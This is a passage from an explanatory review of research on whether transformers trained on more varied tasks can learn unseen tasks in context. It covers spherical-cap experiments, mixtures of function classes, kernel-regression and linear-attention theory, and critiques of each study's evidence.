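Models trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120 degrees, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135 degrees. Without noise, it happened at roughly the same angle in models with two, three and ten layers.

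An ideal predictor for the 120-degree cap could not do this, because it only averages tasks from the cap. Along the line through the pole, these averages go no lower than cos 120° = −0.5, while a task at 175 degrees lies at −0.996. Even the best average therefore leaves a squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformer's error was far below 0.25. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the model generalised because it departed from the ideal predictor for its training mixture.

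On short sequences, models trained on caps with half-angles of up to about 90 degrees beat least squares on tasks within their own caps, while the general models performed much like least squares. Knowing that the task lies in a narrow cap is a large advantage when examples are scarce. If the cap extends 15 degrees from the pole, a learner can answer with the pole itself and have a squared error of at most 0.07 before seeing any examples. Least squares still has an average error of 0.1 after nine noise-free examples, and reaches zero only with the tenth. With many examples, however, the model trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares even on tasks inside its cap.

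Goddard and colleagues also combined the two kinds of task diversity. They limited the number of training tasks to between 4 and 2,048 and trained four models for each combination of task number and half-angle, 480 in all. The results fell into three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
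| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The boundary around the most general regime was diagonal, so the half-angle a model needed depended on the number of tasks. When a wide cap contained few tasks, they were too thinly spread for the model to do well even inside the cap.

The success with as few as 2,048 tasks may be temporary. These models trained on 7.4 million sequences, about one-seventeenth as many as Raventós and colleagues' main transformer. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity suggests that much longer training could make them specialise.

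### How much of the sphere the cap covers

A half-angle of 120 degrees out of 180 sounds like two-thirds of the possible tasks, but it covers much more. The tasks at an angle θ from the pole form a ring of radius sin θ, and in ten dimensions the size of this ring is proportional to sin⁸θ. The cap's share of the sphere is therefore

∫₀^φ sin⁸θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin⁸θ dθ,

where φ is the half-angle. Because sin⁸θ is tiny except near 90 degrees, most of the sphere lies in a broad belt around its equator. A cap that extends well past the equator includes nearly everything.

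| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in 3 dimensions | Share in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 15% | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 105° | 63% | 78% |
| 120° | 75% | 94% |
| 135° | 85% | 99.3% |

When the error became uniform, the training mixture already covered most of the possible tasks: without noise, about 94 per cent, and with noise, more than 99 per cent. Only the remaining tasks were out-of-distribution.

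The missing tasks were also closely related to the training tasks. If a task lies more than 120 degrees from the pole, its negative lies less than 60 degrees from the pole, inside the cap. The two functions have the same outputs with opposite signs, so a model that had learned to flip its predictions whenever the example outputs were flipped could solve every missing task. In principle, such a model would need a cap of only 90 degrees, so the transformers apparently did not learn this symmetry from the smallest cap that would have sufficed.

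Other results make the claim stronger than these percentages suggest. In three dimensions the change still came at around 120 degrees, where the cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere, so near-complete coverage is not always necessary. The models also solved far-side tasks that were a long way from any training task. A task at 175 degrees is 55 degrees from the nearest edge of a 120-degree cap, whereas a new task is typically about 30 degrees from the nearest training task when 2,048 of them are spread at random over the whole sphere in ten dimensions.

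The most interesting models may be those trained on much narrower caps. Once the half-angle reached about 45 degrees, transformers did better on the far side of the sphere than Goddard and colleagues' baseline, which picks the closest task in the cap. In ten dimensions, such a cap contains less than 1 per cent of the sphere. These models also handled tasks whose coefficient vectors were shorter than any in training. They only partly succeeded on the far side, but coverage explains much less of their success there than it does for models trained on wider caps.

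### Nonlinear tasks within a single class

Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in problems other than linear regression. In one, the model had to predict a label of 0 or 1 depending on whether w·x was above zero, so the outputs were not linear, although the boundary between the two labels was. The error became uniform at about 135 degrees.

In another experiment, the tasks were small neural networks with three inputs, three ReLU units and 12 weights. When Goddard and colleagues drew all 12 weights from one sphere, the change came at only about 60 degrees, although the errors at different distances from the pole did not become quite equal. By the same type of calculation, a cap of this size covers about 4 per cent of a sphere in 12 dimensions, which looks much more impressive than the linear result.

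However, distance between weights is a poor measure of distance between functions. Reordering the three ReLU units changes the list of weights but not the function, so a network outside the cap can compute the same function as one inside it. The networks near the pole also had very small output weights, which made their outputs small and their errors low for reasons unrelated to learning. When Goddard and colleagues removed this second problem by drawing the weights of the two layers from separate spheres, the change moved to about 135 degrees. If both caps had this half-angle, they included about 84 per cent of the possible combinations.

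The inputs had to be varied too. In a separate test, Goddard and colleagues let the linear tasks cover the whole sphere but restricted the inputs to a cap. The models began to handle inputs from outside the cap once its half-angle reached about 105 degrees, though the change was less clear.

Even a narrow cap contains tasks in ten independent directions, so none of the linear tests involved a direction entirely absent from training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer fails on the part of a task that lies in a direction missing from training, however many examples it receives.

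More importantly, every task in the main experiment came from one function class. The models trained on linear functions and were tested on other linear functions, so a procedure for fitting lines would solve every task. Kwon and colleagues note that researchers use "task diversity" to mean both the number of tasks from one class and the number of classes, and success with one does not imply success with the other. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on a million linear functions did not help with quadratic ones.

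## Whether mixing function classes helps on functions outside all of them

Training on several function classes might help a model fit functions outside all of them more than training on many functions from one class would, since no narrow procedure fits lines, waves and trees. But the model might just learn each extra class as one more option to choose from.

Suppose a model has trained on straight lines and on single waves, and then receives examples of an unfamiliar function. It could do one of three things:

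- select a known class, by fitting whichever line or wave comes closest to the examples
- combine known classes, for instance by fitting a line and a wave added together, as Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer failed to do
- learn a new class, such as staircases, which no short combination of lines and waves can match

Combining known classes can be hard to tell apart from learning a new one, because a sum of enough waves can approximate almost any curve. Low error on an unfamiliar function doesn't prove either, since a model can often do well on a smooth function of one input by interpolating between nearby examples. Researchers have good evidence that models can select a known class and, after suitable training, combine several, but their experiments do not clearly show a model learning a new one.

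### Selecting among trained classes

Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on several mixtures of function classes, including linear functions with decision trees, and decision trees with small neural networks. Each transformer did about as well on every class in its mixture as a transformer trained on that class alone, although with three kinds of linear function it sometimes needed more examples to do so.

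A transformer can fail to learn a function class even when that class is in its training mixture. In an early version of the mixture of dense and sparse linear functions, the transformer treated every function as dense. The outputs had a variance of 20 for dense functions and 3 for sparse ones, so errors on dense functions counted for much more in training. Rescaling the outputs to equal variance solved the problem, as did raising the share of sparse functions to 87 per cent, which makes the two classes count equally (0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6).

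The mixture also affects which functions a model's predictions lean towards when it has few examples. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on ten classes of wave sums, where the first class contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. After two examples, the transformer's predictions leaned towards low frequencies. This apparent simplicity bias seems to come from the mixture, in which frequency 1 occurred in all ten classes and frequency 10 in only one. A transformer trained on a single class with all ten frequencies showed no such bias, and the predictions of one trained on a mixture weighted towards high frequencies leaned towards high ones.

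Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no bias of their own in context. However, when they weighted the mixture towards high frequencies, training was much slower than on the ordinary mixture for frequencies up to 5 and failed for frequencies up to 10. The network or its training therefore seems to have been biased towards low frequencies, though this limited what the transformer could learn and did not bias its in-context predictions once trained.

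Mixing classes can also make the trained classes themselves easier to learn. In *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?*, Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on linear, quadratic and cubic functions of a single weighted sum of the inputs. They began with linear functions, added quadratic ones after a third of the training and cubic ones after two-thirds. Three of five transformers trained this way learned the quadratic class, while none of five trained only on quadratic functions did. On cubic functions, the transformer trained on all three classes matched one that was trained only on cubic functions and had seen nine times as many of them.

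A transformer that trained on all three classes from the start did worse on the quadratic one, so the order mattered. The classes overlapped, since each quadratic function included a linear part and each cubic function included both simpler parts. The mixture therefore let the network learn a difficult class in stages. Bhasin and colleagues tested only the three classes in the mixture, so their results don't show whether mixing helps on unfamiliar ones.

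### New sets of familiar terms

Panwar and colleagues did test unfamiliar classes, using functions of ten inputs. Multiplying two of the inputs together, or one by itself, gives 55 terms, such as x₁x₂ and x₃². Each function class consisted of all weighted sums of a particular set of ten of these terms, so there were about 29 billion possible classes. They trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 of these classes and tested them on others.

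They compared the transformers with three standard methods. Least squares needs only ten examples if it is given the ten terms to use, but 55 if it has to fit all the terms. Lasso also fits all 55, but it penalises large coefficients in a way that sets many of them to zero, so it can need fewer examples than ordinary least squares when only ten terms matter.

Transformers trained on few classes did badly on new ones. With more training classes, their errors on new classes approached those of least squares with all 55 terms, and eventually those of lasso. Picking the closest training class cannot explain this improvement, because even among 5,000 training classes, the one most similar to a new class typically shares only six of its ten terms.

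The transformers also departed from the ideal predictor for their training mixture. Eleven noise-free examples rule out every training class except the right one, so the ideal predictor would need no more than eleven for any training class. But as the number of training classes rose, the transformers got worse on those classes, until they did equally well on training classes and new ones. In effect, they had learned a procedure for all 29 billion classes and stopped using the list of training classes. With some numbers of training classes this was temporary, and the transformers later lost their ability to handle new classes, much as the transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained on linear functions did.

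The transformers were mostly combining terms they had seen in training, and the new classes were close to the old ones. Every test function was a weighted sum of the same 55 terms, nearly all of which appear somewhere in training once there are 20 classes or more. With ten classes, about seven terms would be missing by chance, which may account for some of the poor results. A term outside the 55, such as x₁x₂x₃, would have been a better test of whether the transformers could learn a new class.

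### Sums and products of waves

Zhang and colleagues' transformer, trained on single sine and cosine waves, did poorly on sums of them. They also tested whether training on one sum would help with others. Their baseline model trained on five single waves with random heights: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. For a second model, they replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x, so both models had the same number of classes and the same amount of data. The table gives their squared errors after more than 30 examples.

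| Test function | Trained on single waves only | Trained on one kind of sum |
|---|---|---|
| sin x + sin 2x (in the second model's training) | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| sin x + cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| sin x + cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| cos x + sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 |
| cos x + cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 |
| sin 2x + cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| All four waves | 0.18 | 0.0007 |

Across the six sums that neither model had trained on, the average error fell from 0.051 to 0.0017. The error fell on every sum except sin x + cos x, where the baseline already did well.

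All the test functions have the form a sin x + b cos x + c sin 2x + d cos 2x. In the baseline's training, at most one of the four coefficients was nonzero in any sequence. The second model also trained on functions in which a and c were both nonzero, and this was enough for it to handle other pairs and even all four at once. This is strong evidence that the model can combine functions it trained on, but again not that it can handle a new class, because the training mixture included all the waves in the test functions. It also suggests that Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer failed on a line plus a wave because its training included no sums.

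Zhang and colleagues then replaced sums with products and varied how many products the models trained on, keeping the number of samples and training steps fixed. With 21 to 30 examples, the average error fell from 0.021 with no products in training to 0.0029 with four. But this average includes the products in the training data. Judging by the errors, three of the seven test products were new to every model. Their average error was 0.031 with no products in training, 0.009 with one, 0.008 with two and 0.007 with four. If those three were indeed new, most of the benefit for unfamiliar products came from training on a single product.

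The results for products deserve less weight than those for sums, because the experiment probably did not compute the products as the paper defines them. The product sin x · cos x equals half of sin 2x, and the baseline had trained on sin 2x with random heights. Yet its error was 0.027 on sin x · cos x, compared with about 0.00002 on sin 2x.

Large models showed a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 on absolute-value and quadratic functions, it could not fit one function applied to the output of another until the fine-tuning data included some of these compositions. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to call software tools, using the same number of training samples for each model. On requests that needed several tools, a model trained only on single-tool requests was 24.1 per cent accurate, and a model trained on multi-tool requests was 29.0 per cent accurate. Adding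 16 worked examples to the input raised these figures to 26.3 and 32.0 per cent. Most of the difference was present without any examples, so this result is weak evidence about in-context learning.

### More kinds of task with the same amount of data

Adding classes often means adding data too, so the clearest comparisons keep the amount of data fixed. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small transformers on a million examples of text replacement. Each example gave a string and a rule, such as "replace aa with bac", and the model had to apply the rule to the first match, turning caaba into cbacba. With fewer than 300 different rules, the models never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw each training rule more than 3,000 times. With over 1,000 rules, they applied new ones reliably.

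The kind of rule mattered as well as the number of rules. Zhang, Wang and Charton trained some models only on rules with a special pattern, such as long runs of repeated letters or text followed by its mirror image. These models did badly on rules with looser patterns. Mixing three kinds of pattern helped, but not with 500 or fewer rules, or when the patterns were too restrictive.

Each input included the rule, so the models did not have to infer it from examples. They were trained on a single operation, replacing one piece of text with another, and every test used it too. The experiment therefore shows how much variety a model may need before it learns a general version of one procedure, but not that the model could then do something else, such as sort the letters.

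Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, gave models a list of candidate rules, followed by examples that one of the rules had produced. The model had to name that rule. Each rule labelled every possible input 0 or 1. After training on 4 to 16 different lists, transformers were almost perfect on new lists of familiar rules. When all the rules on a list were new, transformers in the main experiment were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Mamba, a newer architecture, was nearly perfect on lists of new rules after training on only four lists. LSTMs and a similar design called GRU never did better than guessing.

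The models had clearly learned to select among rules, even ones they had never seen. But the input listed the options, so the models did not have to work out the possible rules themselves. In another test, with six possible inputs, Lin and colleagues compared transformers trained with and without the list. They raised the number of training rules from 8 to 32 and measured how accurately the transformers predicted labels from unfamiliar rules. At the tenth position in the sequence, accuracy rose from 80 to about 99 per cent with the list, but only to 90 per cent without it.

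A model could score about 90 per cent without learning anything about the new rules. There are only six possible inputs, so most test inputs have already appeared among the examples, and the model can copy their labels and guess the rest. It could hardly do better, because the rules were arbitrary and knowing the labels of some inputs is almost no help in predicting the others. This is close to the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem, and more varied training can't help with it.

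Two studies trained language models by reinforcement learning on environments, which are programs that set problems and check the answers. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that drawing 20,000 problems from four programming environments instead of one improved a Qwen3 model's results on two sets of mathematics problems. *RLVE* (2025) reports that training on larger collections of environments improved four language models' results on 50 held-out environments. A single environment could already produce unlimited problems, so the smaller collections were not short of data.

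These are the broadest tests, and they support training on many kinds of task. But before the reinforcement learning began, the models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, which surely included mathematics. The reinforcement learning may have made them better at using methods they already had, so it is unclear whether any of the held-out problems required new ones.

### A different family instead of more functions

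Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, separated the number of functions from their type more carefully. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find inputs that would produce a given output.

The experiments used two families of functions. In the many-to-one family, several inputs can give the same output. One such function averages each digit with the next, and the last with the first, then rounds down, so 135 and 136 both become 243. In the one-to-one family, each output comes from only one input. One of these functions reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, so 642 can come only from 135.

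Pang and Wang used reinforcement learning to train one model on 18 many-to-one functions and another on an equal mixture of these and 18 one-to-one functions. Both models scored about 91 to 92 per cent on six new many-to-one functions. They were then tested on functions whose outputs were one digit longer or shorter than their inputs, unlike any in training. Over three runs, the model trained only on many-to-one functions averaged 5.3 per cent, while the model trained on both kinds averaged 21.7 per cent.

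The improvement is surprising because the one-to-one problems were less like the test, where the model had to find several inputs with the same output. Pang and Wang attribute the improvement to how the model solved the problems. Models sometimes worked out the digits from the code step by step, and sometimes guessed whole strings and checked them. The model trained on one family worked step by step on 85 per cent of the ordinary problems but only 48 per cent of those with a change of length. The model trained on both families did so on 93 per cent of the problems with a change of length. When only one input is correct, guessing whole strings rarely succeeds, so training on such problems rewards working step by step.

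In a control experiment, Pang and Wang instead added more many-to-one functions, to match the number of functions in the mixture of families. This did not improve the results. They conclude that greater diversity does not explain the mixture's benefit, but the control rules out only the larger number of functions as an explanation. Adding the one-to-one family is another way to increase diversity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a new family can help when adding more functions from the same family does not.

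The benefit depends on what the model learns from the new family. When three-quarters of the problems were one-to-one, the model worked step by step even more often than with an equal mixture, but it was less accurate. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers. Other changes, such as shortening the permitted response or restricting the allowed digits, also encouraged step-by-step work without a second family, but the equal mixture was the most accurate overall.

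The functions that change length were new, but they were built mostly from operations similar to those in the training functions, such as sums of neighbouring digits, running totals and remainders. The model was also given each function's code. The result is better explained by the model combining familiar operations than by it learning a new class. Even the better model failed on nearly four out of five problems.

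Pang and Wang also tested both models on six sets of mathematics problems. The model trained on one family averaged 35.9 per cent and the model trained on both averaged 39.8 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent before the reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the benefit extends further, because much of the difference comes from three small competition sets, where it amounts to seven questions in all, and the model trained on both families did slightly worse on MATH500.

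### Splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar steps

A model might also compute an unfamiliar function as a series of familiar steps. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, start from the fact that the ideal predictor cannot select a task outside the support. But if such a task consists of several steps, and each step is a task in the support, the model can carry them out one at a time without giving the complete task any probability.

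In their theorem, the task is a chain of K steps, and the model sees N examples of each. For step k, the ideal predictor's probability of a wrong result is at most βₖe^(−αₖN). Here αₖ measures how clearly each example distinguishes the right step from other known tasks, and βₖ covers everything that does not depend on N. A further term, εₖ, allows for the difference between the real model and the ideal predictor. The error on the whole task is then at most

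(β₁e^(−α₁N) + ε₁) + (β₂e^(−α₂N) + ε₂) + … + (β_K e^(−α_K N) + ε_K).

For example, with ten steps, N = 10, every β equal to 1, every α equal to 0.5 and no error from the model itself, each step contributes at most 0.0067 and the total is at most 0.067. If one step is ambiguous and has an α of only 0.05, it contributes 0.61 by itself, which can make the guarantee almost useless.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

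- Someone supplies the plan. The theorem does not cover how a model might find one.
- Every step is a task that the training mixture included.
- The examples show the result of every step, not just the final answer, and are clear enough to identify each step.
- The bound on each step holds for every intermediate result that the model could correctly reach.
- The model handles each step as a separate problem, with only the examples for that step in its input.

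Under these assumptions, the conclusion is not surprising, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the errors of successive steps is a standard argument. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a model can do a task outside the support without learning anything new, since the plan combines the steps.

Tong and colleagues illustrate this with seven-digit addition. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on six-digit sums, then gave it two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. The first plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10 and a final step to combine the results, all of which the model had extra training on. The second plan required seven-digit additions along the way, which the model could not do reliably. The model's confidence in the correct results was steadier under the first plan. The second plan worked less well than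 asking for the answer directly.

The comparison heavily favours the first plan. The model had 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in that plan. It had no extra examples for the seven-digit additions in the other plan, which were no easier than the original problem. The experiment confirms that a bad plan can be worse than none, but it cannot show how much a good plan helps without extra training on its steps.

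The theorem does not cover the sum of a line and a wave either, because it assumes that the examples contain the intermediate values. The examples given to Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer contained only the total at each point, not the line's share of it. A natural approach is to fit the line, subtract it and fit a wave to what remains, but the transformer would have had to find the intermediate values itself.

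## Why a trained network can solve tasks its training never included

Training pushes a network towards the ideal predictor for its training mixture, and *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) assumes that a powerful enough network, trained to optimality, becomes that predictor. The ideal predictor gives no probability to tasks that the mixture doesn't include, so it should fail on them. But the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on 120-degree caps did well on the far side of the sphere, and those that Raventós and colleagues trained on a fixed list of functions did well on new ones.

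In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) use "Bayes gap" to mean the extra error of a network that has not matched the ideal predictor. Closing this gap always lowers the error on the training distribution but can raise it on tasks outside that distribution's support, so networks that succeed on those tasks do so because of something other than the training mixture.

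Training also does little to control a network's answers to sequences from tasks outside the cap. Without noise, ten examples determine a linear function of ten inputs, so a longer sequence from outside the cap never occurs in training. With noise, such sequences are possible but too rare to expect among the 7.4 million on which the transformers trained. At the noise level Goddard and colleagues used, 50 examples of a task 175 degrees from the pole are typically about 10²⁰ times less probable under the closest task in a 135-degree cap than under their own task.

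Tong and colleagues make a similar point about instructions. If training never paired an instruction with the intended task, the training distribution does not determine how a model should respond to that pairing, so the response depends on the model itself. They prove that enough examples can outweigh one unfamiliar instruction, because the evidence grows with the number of examples while the instruction's effect stays fixed. The proof assumes that the model extends its behaviour smoothly to the new instruction.

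It is harder to explain why a network's answers should be correct where its training didn't constrain them. They could as easily be erratic, as they were when Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer was given the sum of a line and a wave.

### What the ideal predictor can reach

The ideal predictor's estimate is an average of training tasks, so it always lies in the convex hull of the training cap. It can lie outside the cap itself, because an average of points on a sphere usually lies inside the sphere. For example, if training covers the whole sphere, the estimate before any examples is the centre. Goddard and colleagues therefore overstate the limit when they write that the estimate "must always be contained in" the cap.

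Averages of tasks from a 120-degree cap still cannot reach the opposite pole, because they get at most halfway there from the centre. But the correction does reduce the unavoidable error. The training tasks closest to the opposite pole are 60 degrees away from it and give a squared error of 1, the same as always answering zero, while the closest average, at the halfway point, gives only 0.25. With enough examples, though, the ideal predictor would move away from that average and settle on whichever training task happened to fit best, so its error would approach 1.

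The same arithmetic makes the results for narrow caps less impressive. Goddard and colleagues use the closest task in the cap as their baseline. For a 45-degree cap and a test task at 175 degrees, this baseline has a squared error of 3.3, and the best average of tasks in the cap has an error of 2.9. Always answering zero gives an error of 1, so a transformer can beat the baseline without inferring much about the task.

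### How kernel regression learns

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain success on unseen tasks with a much simpler learner than a transformer. Kernel regression uses a fixed formula K(z, z′), the kernel, to measure how similar two inputs are. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs z₁, …, zₙ:

f(z) = a₁K(z, z₁) + a₂K(z, z₂) + … + aₙK(z, zₙ).

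Training sets the numbers a₁, …, aₙ so that f matches the training outputs, and does not change K. A neural network can also change how it represents its inputs, which researchers call feature learning.

A fixed kernel still has an inductive bias. Take single numbers as inputs and let

K(x, x′) = 1 + 0.1xx′ + 0.01(xx′)².

Given one training point, x = 1 and y = 1, the method returns f(x) = 0.90 + 0.09x + 0.009x², which is almost constant. Adding the point x = −1, y = −1 changes the answer to exactly f(x) = x. This kernel favours the constant term over the linear term and the linear term over the quadratic, and the method relies on the less favoured terms only when it needs them to fit the data. More generally, a kernel ranks a set of component functions, and the lower a component ranks, the more examples the method needs to learn it.

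### From the average task to a general solution

In Turnbull and Simon's experiments, each training input z is a whole sequence, including the query, written as one list of numbers. With seven examples and five-dimensional inputs, z has 47 entries. The tasks come from a fixed set of linear functions, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. The kernels rank component functions by polynomial degree, which is roughly the number of entries of z that each function multiplies together.

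With more training sequences, the learner passes through three phases:

1. It learns a component of degree one, which applies the average training task to the query and ignores the examples.
2. It learns a component of degree three, which multiplies each output yᵢ by its input xᵢ and by the query x. If the training tasks average to zero, the prediction is about d/(L + d + 1) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where d is the number of inputs, L is the number of examples and each input has variance 1/d.
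3. It learns components of higher degree, which pull its predictions towards the tasks on the training list.

The formula in the second phase contains none of the training tasks. It estimates whichever linear function produced the examples, so it also works on linear functions that were not in training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found nearly the same calculation in linear attention.

The theory predicts the second phase at about L²d²/2 training sequences, or about 600 for L = 7 and d = 5. With 16 training tasks, the theory's predictions matched kernel regression up to 50,000 sequences, the most tested. The third phase takes far longer, so Turnbull and Simon looked for it in networks whose internal features stay at their random starting values. These networks' error on new tasks fell as they learned the degree-three component, then rose again after about ten million sequences.

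On this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialised one. Training pushes the network towards the specialised solution throughout, but the parts it learns first happen to work for every linear function. This would explain why Carroll and colleagues' transformers could solve new tasks for a while and then lost the ability.

It also suggests that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. For functions of three inputs, Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with an average of zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They trained a network with fixed random features on these four tasks, with 96 examples per sequence. The network began to learn the degree-three component after about a million sequences, and solved new tasks almost perfectly once it had learned that component. After a billion sequences,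 it still had not memorised the four training tasks. The test tasks came from a normal distribution, and more than four in five lay outside the tetrahedron, the convex hull of the training tasks. Training on randomly drawn tasks requires many more of them, because a small sample is usually spread unevenly.

Transformers learn features, so the theory may not apply to them. To test whether it does, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks, each list with zero average and equal variance in every direction. They varied the kurtosis, a statistic that depends on fourth powers of the coefficients and reflects how often extreme values occur. All the transformers first approached the general solution. The one trained on an ordinary random list began to memorise first, one trained on a list with 30 per cent of the usual excess kurtosis began later, and one trained on a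 list with no excess kurtosis stayed general throughout training. The ordinary list was also slightly skewed and the other two were not, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of kurtosis. The results are strong evidence because every list had the same number of tasks, so task count can't explain the differences.

The kernel account links general solutions to the simplicity bias of random networks. The training tasks determine the specialised solution, and the network's bias determines which parts of that solution it learns first. For linear tasks, the simplest useful part is also the general one, but this need not be true for other tasks. A simplicity bias helps with unseen tasks only if the simple part of the specialised solution also works for them.

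The theory covers linear tasks, normally distributed inputs and kernels that do not change when all the sequences are rotated together. Its degree-three formula is a crude estimator. With L examples and d inputs, it recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, which is 96 per cent in the tetrahedron experiment but only 54 per cent with seven examples and five inputs. Garg and colleagues' transformer was almost exact after 40 examples of a 20-input function, where this formula would recover about 66 per cent. Trained transformers must therefore use a better estimator than the degree-three term, even if they use that term earlier in training.

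### Applying the kernel account to caps

Goddard and colleagues observed that early in training on a 45-degree cap, a transformer used only the part of each input that pointed along the pole, as it would if it were applying the average task. This fits Turnbull and Simon's first phase, although they do not discuss spherical caps.

The mean and variance of the tasks in a cap may also help to explain why wide caps are enough. In ten dimensions, the mean of a 90-degree cap lies 0.26 of the way from the centre to the pole, and the variance along the pole is a third of that in any other direction. For a 120-degree cap, the mean is at 0.04 and the variance along the pole is 80 per cent of that in other directions. By these measures, a 120-degree cap is almost the same as the whole sphere.

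However, this cannot be the full explanation. In three dimensions, the average task in a 120-degree cap is at 0.25 and the variance along the pole is only half the variance in other directions, yet the network still switched to a general solution at about the same angle.

### One task for each input dimension

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many training tasks a simpler model needs. The model has one layer of linear attention and trains on k random linear functions of d inputs. The paper lets d, k, the sequence length and the number of sequences all grow together, so the errors depend only on ratios such as k/d.

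They then compared the model's error on new tasks with its error on the training tasks. For noise-free data with very long sequences and ample training, the difference between the two approaches

1 − k/d if k is less than d, and 0 if k is greater than d,

on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 100 inputs and 50 training tasks, the difference is 0.5.

The result depends on how many directions the training tasks cover. The model averages the products of inputs and outputs, then multiplies the average by a matrix learned in training. Fifty tasks cover only 50 of the 100 directions, so training does not fit the matrix to the other 50, which on average contain half of a new task's squared length. Once the number of tasks k reaches the input dimension d, the tasks normally cover every direction. With shorter sequences, the difference remains at k = d, then shrinks roughly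 in proportion to d/k as k grows. A predictor that only stored the training tasks would need a number of them that grows exponentially with d.

Lu and colleagues present this transition as a theory of what Raventós and colleagues observed, but the two thresholds are far apart. With eight inputs, Lu and colleagues' threshold of k = d is eight tasks, while Raventós and colleagues' main transformer needed about 16,000. The simplified model has only about d² adjustable values, and Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the specialised solution. Lu and colleagues' threshold therefore marks the point where the tasks cover every direction, while Raventós and colleagues' threshold marks the point where a network that could store the whole list of tasks stops doing so.

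Some steps of the derivation are not fully rigorous, but simulations with 100 inputs agree with it. One prediction also held in larger, nonlinear transformers, whose error peaked when the number of training sequences reached a certain multiple of d², another case of double descent.

### Alignment between training and test tasks

Covering a direction once may not be enough if the test tasks depend on it heavily. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the same model to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. The part of the error that depends on how well the training and test tasks match is a sum of the test tasks' variance over all directions, with more weight on directions in which the training tasks vary little.

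A simple version of the measure divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averages the results. If the training tasks have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 in two directions and the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If the test tasks have variances of 0.4 and 1.6 instead, it is (0.4/1.6 + 1.6/0.4)/2, or about 2.1. The full measure also accounts for noise and for the limited number of tasks and examples.

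Letey and colleagues tested the measure on two-layer transformers with ordinary attention. For a fixed training distribution, it ranked the test distributions almost exactly in order of the transformers' errors, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). The simple ratio did nearly as well, at 0.96. The setting favoured both measures, because all the tasks were linear and the training and test distributions varied along the same axes.

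According to the theory, adding training tasks can raise the error on test tasks that point in directions the training distribution barely covers. When training tasks are few, concentrating them in the directions that matter most can also work better than drawing them from the test distribution, because the model then learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. Both results apply to the simplified model, but they are a reason not to assume that more variety always helps.

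### Reaching tasks with zero training probability

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2025) gives the clearest proof that a model can solve tasks with zero training probability. In the simplest case, every training function depends on either the first input or the second, but never both. Its coefficients are (a, 0) or (0, b), so the function x₁ + x₂, with coefficients (1, 1), has zero probability.

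The general theorem replaces the two axes with two r-dimensional subspaces at right angles, and places the test tasks at any angle θ between them. The model is one layer of linear attention with the best possible weights for the training mixture. If the noise has variance σ², the training sequences have n examples, the test sequences have at least as many, and

n > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1),

then the expected squared error is below σ² + δ at every angle. For r = 5 without noise, more than 99 examples guarantee an error below 0.5, compared with 5 for always answering zero.

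With long sequences, the model in effect projects the true coefficients onto the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all weighted sums of those tasks. The task (1, 1) lies in the span of the two axes, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The projection removes any part of a task that lies outside the span. For a model trained on one r-dimensional subspace, the error approaches r sin²θ + σ², where θ is now the angle between the test tasks and that subspace. At 30 degrees, the model misses a quarter of the task's variance.

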